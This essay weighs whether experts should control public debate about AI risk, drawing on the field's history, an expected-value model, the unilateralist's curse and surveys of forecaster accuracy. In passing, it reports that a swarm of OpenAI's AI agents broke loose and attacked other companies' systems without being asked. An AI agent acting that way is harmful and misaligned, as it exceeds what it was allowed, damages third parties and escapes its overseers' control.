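# Should experts try to control the public debate about AI risk?

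## What would it mean for experts to control the debate about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. For years, the people who studied it discussed it mostly with one another, AI companies and officials. Now the wider public has joined in, and experts disagree about their own role in the debate. Some think experts should keep the main say over how the public discusses the danger, because their views are more accurate and the stakes are so high. Others reply that such control is undemocratic, cuts experts off from correction, and destroys trust once people notice it.

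In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a list posted in November, Katja Grace (2026) wrote that one of her minority opinions is that involving the public is not very dangerous. She wrote that some people in her circle picture the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken".

### The terms

People can mean quite different things by "AI risk". Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, expect human extinction if anyone builds an AI far beyond human ability with today's methods (*The Problem*, 2025). Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a longer and milder list in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. The definition above covers all of these.

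An expert here is someone with specialised knowledge that bears on AI risk, which can be of several kinds. AI researchers at large know how the systems work, safety researchers study how they go wrong, and company employees see models before anyone else does. Forecasters practise putting odds on events, and social scientists know something about how publics and governments react. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers at large, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is evidence about what people who know AI think of it, but it doesn't show that they know how voters respond to a warning, which is a large part of what anyone managing a debate would need to know.

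Public debate means discussion open to citizens, media, politicians and campaigners, as opposed to talks among specialists and officials. The field's own web forums fall somewhere in between, because anyone can read them but few outsiders do. Influence is any effect on what others believe, including the effect of a good argument made openly. Control is one kind of influence. It means deciding what people hear, from whom and in what terms, by means other than persuading them with arguments they can check.

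### From open argument to control

Publishing evidence is the clearest case of influence without control. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. The agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and the company Hugging Face was among the targets. Amodei cites the investigation in arguing for slower development, and a reader who doubts his account of the incident can read METR's.

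Everyone who speaks about AI risk also chooses which risks to stress and how to describe them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, as well as the later swing towards talk of opportunity alone. Campaigners must also choose how much to stress jobs, surveillance and child safety. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that safety advocates have long worried that these everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of any eventual law. It also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. An expert who stresses extinction is steering the debate, and so is one who leads with jobs to get a hearing for extinction,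 but neither can stop others from raising what they leave out.

Agreeing on a common message is a further step towards control because experts have to coordinate. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger and colleagues note that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The statement contains no argument for readers to check, so its force comes from their trust in the people who signed it. Still, signatories remained free to give their own views, and Hinton has since put the danger at 10% on one occasion and above 50% on another.

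Experts could also try to control who speaks for the field. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its Director of Public Engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reports that clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Any organisation may choose its own spokesman, and Sherman, who said he regretted the words, kept campaigning elsewhere. This would look more like control if the field's funders and institutes had agreed that nobody should give him a platform.

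Experts who keep their concerns from the public are controlling the debate in the full sense. A 2022 forum post, *Alignment is hard, communicating that is harder*, described a rough consensus within effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the field's early money and talent, that bluntness about AI risk in public "would cause social havoc", though this was only one writer's impression. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has since described something similar from inside a company. In posts reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press to sound sensible, while he hears the same people express fear. The public may not get all the facts, either. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone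 Dies: One Year Closer*, OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and hacking other companies in July, OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that things had been much worse. These three are fierce critics of the company, but their complaint doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because people can't weigh an incident they haven't heard about.

The most extreme form of control is getting opponents excluded from the debate. In the closest recent example, the targets are safety researchers. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". He traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, though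 he also found heavy posting from people with no known link to any of them. Some of this is ordinary argument, and Johnston grants that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. It counts as an attempt at exclusion only where the aim is to stop people listening to a speaker, whatever reasons the speaker gives.

Hardly anyone objects to experts publishing evidence or choosing what to emphasize. The dispute begins when they agree on a common message. Such a message is still open argument if experts who disagree remain free to say so and the public can find out that they do. But if experts have to keep quiet about their doubts in order to join, the group has begun to decide what the public hears.

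### How the question arose

The AI safety field was cautious about publicity early on. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject from a few blogs to the bestseller lists. According to Transformer, it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which was an awkward result for people who feared a race. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark also warned of the danger in the press that year. But a 2017 blog post, *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, described the predominant view among people working on safety, which was that only research was useful for now and even outreach to elites should wait. The reasons it listed were that nobody yet knew how to make AI safe, so there was little to ask of governments; that regulation might restrict careful developers and leave the field to careless ones; and that working on AI safety then was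 like working on climate change in 1900. The post's author found this view plausible for regulation but was not persuaded that friendly, careful outreach would do harm.

This led to an insider strategy of working through officials, companies and specialists instead of the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the strategy with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. These gains proved fragile, as President Trump rescinded the order and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its law.

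In 2023, open letters brought AI risk to the public's attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered signatures for a pause in training the most powerful models, and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed. Amodei now thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because people could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from such weak ones. Others thought the field had wasted a decade. The pseudonymous robo complained in *robo's Shortform* (2024) that people who wanted to stop dangerous AI had spent 2013 to 2023 researching how to build AI, considered it "gauche" to ask governments for a ban, and had no plan ready when the public turned out to be receptive.

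MIRI made the sharpest turn. It had done technical research for most of its life and, in Transformer's telling, had treated mass persuasion as a distraction. Duleba, in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, announced that policy and communications now came first, and MIRI stated the objective baldly: to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One reason, according to *MIRI's 2024 end of year update*, was that few scientists were explaining the situation candidly to policymakers or the public. A bestselling book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares came out in 2025. By November 2026, as rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, relates, MIRI had launched an advertising campaign with plans for cinemas and New York streets. (rcc liked the idea and thought the advertisement poor: it never says what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone.)

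On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced his resignation and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about what the builders believe, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Polling that Johnston cites suggests the issue gained more public salience in one week than in the whole year before.

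On the 12th Amodei called for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm like OpenAI's with greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In November Amodei (2026) followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must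 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Amodei wrote that "society must have a say" and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but calls it a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, since each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot, independent of both companies and governments. By the autumn of 2026 the public was involved in the debate, and the argument had moved from whether to include it to who sets the agenda.

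### Speaking, mobilising, controlling

Much of the quarrel conflates three separate questions. The first is whether experts should speak in public. The forum post *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage* urged the field to seek as much attention as possible, and a person can agree with that without wanting marches. The second is whether experts should mobilise the public, meaning ask people to act. Wiblin (2026) does this in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue important enough, and that millions of people could help to change this. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer quotes, opposes a popular movement because he fears it would lose sight of extinction and waste the experts' credibility. The third question is whether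 experts should hide anything from the public, and Leicht's opposition to a movement doesn't commit him to that.

The remaining question is whether experts should control what the public hears, and the other two questions don't settle it. An expert who stays out of the debate controls nobody, unless the silence is part of an agreement among the few people who know about the risk. A public strategy, which seeks change by informing or mobilising citizens, can be as controlled as a closed meeting if its organisers choose a message for its effect and leave out their own doubts.

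The case for control, then, needs more than the claim that experts know a lot about AI. It depends on all of these premises:

- The experts who would hold control judge AI risk more accurately than the public does, on the questions actually under debate.
- The stakes are high enough, and policy follows public debate closely enough, for that difference in accuracy to change what happens.
- Experts have control to keep, or some way of getting it.
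- A wider debate would go worse than a managed one, for instance because views on AI risk would come to follow party identity, and the public would not make up for this by catching the experts' mistakes.
- Experts have a right to decide what others hear, or the danger is grave enough to override the lack of one.
- The gain survives the loss of trust if people find out.
- Nothing milder, such as speaking frankly and publishing the evidence, would do the job as well.

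## What is the expected-value argument for keeping control?

People who want experts to keep control of the debate about AI risk mostly argue that this should lead to better decisions on average. Decision theorists have an exact way to calculate that average, and part of the argument looks weaker when one does the calculation.

The expected value of an action is the average of what its possible outcomes are worth, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, because it keeps the walker dry but is a nuisance to carry. Leaving it behind is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker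 should take the umbrella. The values needn't be selfish or financial, so one can do the same calculation for human survival.

### The premises

Hardly anyone sets out the argument for control in full. The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* comes close. Its author leans towards treating extinction risk as "a technocratic issue" because a narrow audience is less likely to split along party lines, because it is hard to avoid demagoguery when persuading large masses of people, and because lobbying officials is quicker than changing the public's mind. This is a case for talking mainly to officials, and the author accepts that some groups may do better to address the public. Getting from there to control takes those premises of the case for control that concern consequences. In short:

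1. Experts judge AI risk more accurately than the public does.
2. Public debate affects policy.
3. Policy affects the chance of a very large loss.
4. Experts can keep control of the debate.
5. The side effects of control are smaller than the gain.

If all five hold, control has the higher expected value. The argument doesn't cover whether experts have a right to control what others hear, or whether something milder would work as well.

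Decent evidence supports the claim that public debate affects policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe the link between public support and policy as complex but well established. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, gives the example of a 2025 US federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, helped persuade 99 senators to remove it. However, *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* points out that bureaucrats deal with biological weapons and asteroids without any popular demand, and that voters seem to have had little to do with early AI measures such as export controls. This is a reason to ignore public opinion rather than to control it, because if officials will act sensibly whatever voters think, there is little to gain from managing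 what voters hear.

The claim that policy affects a very large loss is mostly based on expert judgement, since nobody can measure the effect yet. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts considered 24 risks. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five, including cyberattacks and weapons, the centralisation of power, and unemployment and inequality. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the experts want stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. So they evidently believe that policy matters, though their figures imply that moderate policies would leave much of the danger in place.

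The argument also needs some reason to expect an open debate to go worse than a managed one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he thinks this has already happened, and that the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 was bound to leave the issue polarised and gridlocked. In 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why the funder Open Philanthropy was making AI a priority. It warned that drawing attention to the danger could lead to inaccurate media coverage and then premature regulation, and could turn AI researchers against the subject. Karnofsky used what he called an expected-value framework and concluded that people in the field should be careful and well connected, which is far short of controlling anyone.

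Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count a damaged debate as a source of existential risk. They warn that alarmism can wear out the audience and that politicisation can tie people's views to their party. They also warn that caution can do damage. Researchers may stop sharing information because they think it too dangerous, and the paper cites work suggesting that climate scientists understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. Critch and Krueger recommend monitoring whether AI researchers feel comfortable giving their honest views to each other and to the public. One can therefore believe that human survival depends on the quality of the debate and still think that control would make the debate worse.

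### How likely must control be to succeed?

Experts can try to control the debate, but they may fail. The model below is a simple illustration that uses invented numbers and isn't based on any published study.

Suppose that the debate will end in one of two policies, a better one and a worse one. Let E be the chance of the better policy if experts control the debate, and O the chance if the debate is open. Let F be the chance after experts have tried to take control, failed, and lost their credibility. F is lower than O because the public then holds its debate anyway, and no longer believes the people who know most. Finally, let s be the chance that an attempt at control succeeds. An attempt leads to the better policy with probability sE + (1 − s)F, so it pays only if

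sE + (1 − s)F > O,

which, as long as E is greater than F, is the same as

s > (O − F) / (E − F).

The numerator is how much worse a failed attempt is than leaving the debate open, and the denominator is how much better a successful attempt is than a failed one.

If E = 0.70, O = 0.55 and F = 0.40, expert control is 15 percentage points better than open debate, and a failed attempt is 15 points worse. The threshold is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50, so experts should attempt control only if they are more likely than not to succeed. If they judge their chance to be 40%, they should leave the debate open, even though they are right that they would run it better.

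The calculation so far assumes that experts and the public agree on what makes a policy better, but they may not. Compared with most voters, company employees might accept more danger for faster progress, and safety researchers might give up more present prosperity for distant generations. Experts who are right about every fact could then still steer towards a policy that the public, with the same facts, would reject. If this lowers E from 0.70 to 0.60, judged by the public's values, the threshold rises to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. If E falls to 0.55, control is no better than open debate even when it is certain to succeed.

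The threshold moves just as much when the other numbers change:

| Situation | E | O | F | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Experts' values differ from the public's | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Failure costs little credibility | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Failure costs a lot of credibility | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Open debate goes fairly well | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

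The case for control is strongest when failure does little harm, for example because the attempt ends before anybody notices it. If half of all failures did no harm, the average chance after a failure would be 0.475, and the threshold would drop from 0.50 to about 0.33. But Leicht gives a reason to expect failures to do harm. He argues that when a movement turns out to have been incubated by groups with an agenda, policymakers also start to dismiss its genuine support. He is writing about campaigns, but a managed debate could lead policymakers to dismiss honest expert advice in the same way.

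The last row matters for anyone choosing between control and a milder option. If experts improve the open debate, O rises, and control then needs a higher chance of success to be the better choice.

To succeed, experts also have to keep control until the policy is settled. If they have a 90% chance of keeping it in any one year, and each year is independent, their chance of keeping it for seven years is about 48%, which is already too low in the starting case.

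### Why the stakes cancel out

These calculations don't depend on the size of the danger. Let V be the value of the better policy, counting the worse one as zero. Attempting control is then worth V × [sE + (1 − s)F], and open debate is worth V × O. V multiplies both values, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The threshold in the starting case is 0.50 whether V is a billion dollars or human survival.

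This follows from a general rule about expected utility, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which action ranks highest. If every value in the umbrella example were a thousand times larger, the walker would compare 5,000 with 4,000 and still take the umbrella.

The stakes do matter against a cost that stays the same however large they are. Manipulating people might be such a cost, if it is a wrong in itself apart from any effect on policy. Call it C. Attempting control is then worthwhile only if

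V × [sE + (1 − s)F − O] > C.

In the starting case, a 60% chance of success makes the bracket 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03. If C is 10 and V is 100, the attempt gains 3, which is less than C, so experts shouldn't make it. If V is 1,000, it gains 30, and the wrong is worth committing, at least for someone willing to trade wrongs against benefits. If the chance of success is only 40%, the bracket becomes −0.03, and with V still at 1,000 the attempt loses 30 even before counting the wrong. Raising V to a million increases that loss to 30,000.

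High stakes can therefore justify the moral wrongs involved in an attempt that improves the odds, but they aren't evidence that it improves them. This is easy to overlook because arguments about extinction so often focus on how much is at stake. Bostrom (2013) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value". That may well be right, but on the same theories a small increase in the risk is an enormous expected loss, and a botched attempt to control the debate could cause such an increase. Amodei similarly says of regulation that people who think human survival justifies any measure mostly provoke a backlash.

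A defender of control might reply that the stakes change the probabilities. People who believe everyone's life depends on a secret may keep it better, which would raise s. But journalists and political opponents will look harder, and the public may be slower to forgive experts it catches managing a question of survival, which would lower F. I doubt anyone can say in advance which effect is larger, and either way the argument would need evidence about E, O, F and s.

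The model is also crude because it has only two outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that an exclusive focus on preventing existential catastrophe would be justified only if likely futures were either extremely good or not, with little in between. A managed debate might prevent extinction but still leave power in very few hands, and a fuller model would need to give that outcome its own value. Scaling up all the values together would still not change the ranking.

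Expected value is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, lists risk-aversion, imprecise probabilities, incommensurable goods and unbounded value as the main challenges to it. Risk-aversion makes no difference here, since with only two outcomes a cautious person also wants the higher chance of the better one. Imprecise probabilities are more of a problem. If experts can say only that s is between 0.3 and 0.7, they can't use a threshold of 0.50 to decide what to do.

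### The unilateralist's curse

A separate argument about who should speak does not depend on the public being ignorant. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want only the common good, and any of whom can take some step alone. If each member acts whenever they judge the step beneficial, it will be taken too often, because only one person has to overrate it.

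Suppose five safety researchers know of the same alarming but shaky result, and any of them could take it to the press. Publicity would do harm, with a value of −1. The researchers privately estimate that value at −2.2, −1.5, −1.1, −0.6 and +0.4. Their average estimate is correct, and four of them would keep quiet, but the fifth expects publicity to do good and calls a journalist.

The risk of a mistaken release grows with the number of researchers who can act alone. If each researcher independently has probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one of N researchers does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken release is then about 50% with four researchers, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. This happens even if nobody in the group is selfish or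 biased. A larger group's average estimate is more reliable, but the decision depends on its most optimistic member, whose error tends to be larger in a larger group.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The members can pool their information before anyone acts. Each can demand a stronger case than usual before acting alone, because someone who acts alone is probably the most optimistic person in the group. Or they can let the group decide while keeping their own opinions, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". In the example, a majority vote lowers the chance of a mistake to about 3%, since at least three of the five researchers would have to make the same one. As a real precedent, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to halt recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year.

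The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the result depends on people acting naively on their first impression. A fully rational researcher would reason that her choice matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, and that their silence is a sign she has missed something. If everyone reasons this way, the chance of disaster doesn't approach certainty as the group grows. They still make plenty of mistakes, and the post finds that a majority vote reduces these much faster, so the practical advice is again to talk to one another. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that society often has its own safeguards, such as the many stages of testing between a promising molecule and a drug. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three descriptions.

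This is a good argument for coordination among experts. Before publishing something that could do serious and irreversible harm, such as a method for making a weapon, a researcher should find out whether others have the same information and why they have kept it to themselves. It is a much weaker argument for holding back an opinion or a warning. The curse is milder when people can undo a step, and other experts can correct a mistaken warning by answering it in public. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also observes that writing has no effect until many readers have agreed with it.

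The curse also works in reverse, so good steps happen too rarely when any one member can block them. Suppose the five researchers agree that nobody will warn the public unless all of them consent, and that a warning would be worth +1. The same arithmetic gives a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it. A pact of silence is also vulnerable to a single member, since anyone in it can end it by speaking out. If each of 14 experts has an independent 5% chance of speaking out, the chance that all of them stay quiet is about 49%.

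None of this gives experts authority over anyone else. The remedies are restraints that people who share a goal place on themselves, and citizens, journalists and politicians who want different things from AI don't belong to that group. Bostrom and colleagues raise, but leave open, the possibility that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, which would include the public. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that counting outsiders' votes might give a different answer. An employee who reveals an incident that an AI company has hidden could be in a similar position.

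Conformity has drawbacks even among experts. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists pressures that already hold dissenters back, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make matters worse where such pressures are already too strong. Voting corrects errors only to the extent that they are independent. Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that an "echo chamber" of close technical advisers and effective altruists might be distorting his organisation's thinking. If experts have picked up the same mistake from one another, a vote among them will confirm it, and the people best placed to notice it are outside the group.

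## Are the experts more accurate than the public?

The case for control begins with the claim that experts judge AI risk better than the public does. That depends on whether they are judging what AI can do now, what it will do and when, how likely a catastrophe is, or how much risk is acceptable. Anyone with access to a model can test what it does today, and we can check forecasts about next year's models next year. Nobody can score a probability of extinction, because there is only one trial and nobody would survive to check a forecast that came true. No future event will show who is right about how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or faster growth.

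### What AI can do now

The public isn't far behind experts in judging what AI can do now, although experts should do best on this question. Experts run the tests, company employees use models before release, and a wrong claim about a current model rarely survives for long. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups largely agree about AI's present abilities, though they have had different experiences with them. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% say it cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff.

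Experts' advantage over the public is mostly inside information about unreleased models or incidents like the one with OpenAI's agents. They would lose this advantage if they shared the information.

### What AI will do, and when

The same surveys show that Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the public does. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs. The groups don't seem to disagree about economics. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Employees of an AI company have obvious reasons to expect a lot from AI, and these forecasts can't be checked for years, but some older ones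 already can be.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts in fields relevant to human survival and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. There were 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

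| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters, though they too were surprised every time. That may be only because they were more enthusiastic about technology. The median expert predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50, so the more optimistic forecast was less accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

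Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile. This is the best evidence that experts forecast better than ordinary people. However, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, so a layperson using either rule would have done at least as well as a typical expert. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly.

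The institute has since set up a standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to track the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. Its experts disagree a great deal. When asked whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, the most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result yet. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem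 was about 2054.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's spring 2026 survey, in which all three groups forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. Within weeks, AI had passed the public's forecast and come close to the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

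Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to score, including some of his own, so this isn't a neutral test. But if he is right, a forecaster's commercial interest is a poor guide to whether the forecast is wrong.

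Forecasting technology is also different from forecasting society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people. Most were junior AI professionals, and three-quarters of the group saw more than a 10% chance that AI surpassing humans at every task would end extremely badly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, about three times the actual figure of roughly 0.6%. One question about such a small percentage proves little, but it is relevant because anyone who wants to manage a public debate has to predict how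 the public will react.

### How likely catastrophe is

Short-run accuracy has not shown whose view of extinction to believe, which makes it less useful to the case for control. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, and months of structured debate did little to narrow the gap. When the first questions resolved, the institute found that the more accurate participants had not leaned towards either view. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

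This doesn't show that the two are unrelated. Only 38 questions had resolved, many had nothing to do with AI, and the participants' scores were too similar to separate good forecasters from bad ones very clearly. Someone can also expect very capable AI soon and think it will be safe, so underestimating AI's progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating its dangers. Nothing in the record so far shows who is right about whether it will be safe. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that experts judge relative risks in aviation more accurately than novices, but aviation experts have a century of crashes to learn from.

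Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with about 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. They said how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad overall. These are the averages, on a scale from −100 to +100:

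| Rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Usefulness | +15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, safer and more useful than the public did. AI destroying humanity and AI escaping human control were among the few scenarios they thought much less likely. The groups agreed on much of the ranking, with a correlation of 0.73 between their ratings of likelihood. The sample of 119 experts was small, and the researchers recruited most of them through their own contacts and published email addresses. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the rest claimed to be well informed or to know the basics. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The study measures how far the groups differ, but it can't yet show which of them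 is right because the ten-year period isn't over.

A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in answers collected from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier poll. Safety researchers sound much more worried. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

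So it matters which experts would be in control. AI researchers at large, if they passed on what they believed in these surveys, would try to calm a public they think worries too much, while safety researchers would try to alarm a public they think worries too little. Each group could sincerely claim to be correcting popular errors. The gap may have narrowed since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier development. The public has also heard the warnings, and most Americans now see some risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

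These surveys seem to conflict with others in which researchers give extinction a substantial probability. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, found a median estimate of about a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such a number. They think it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are, and keeps them from describing the risk in other terms. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3%, and alignment and control for another 4%.

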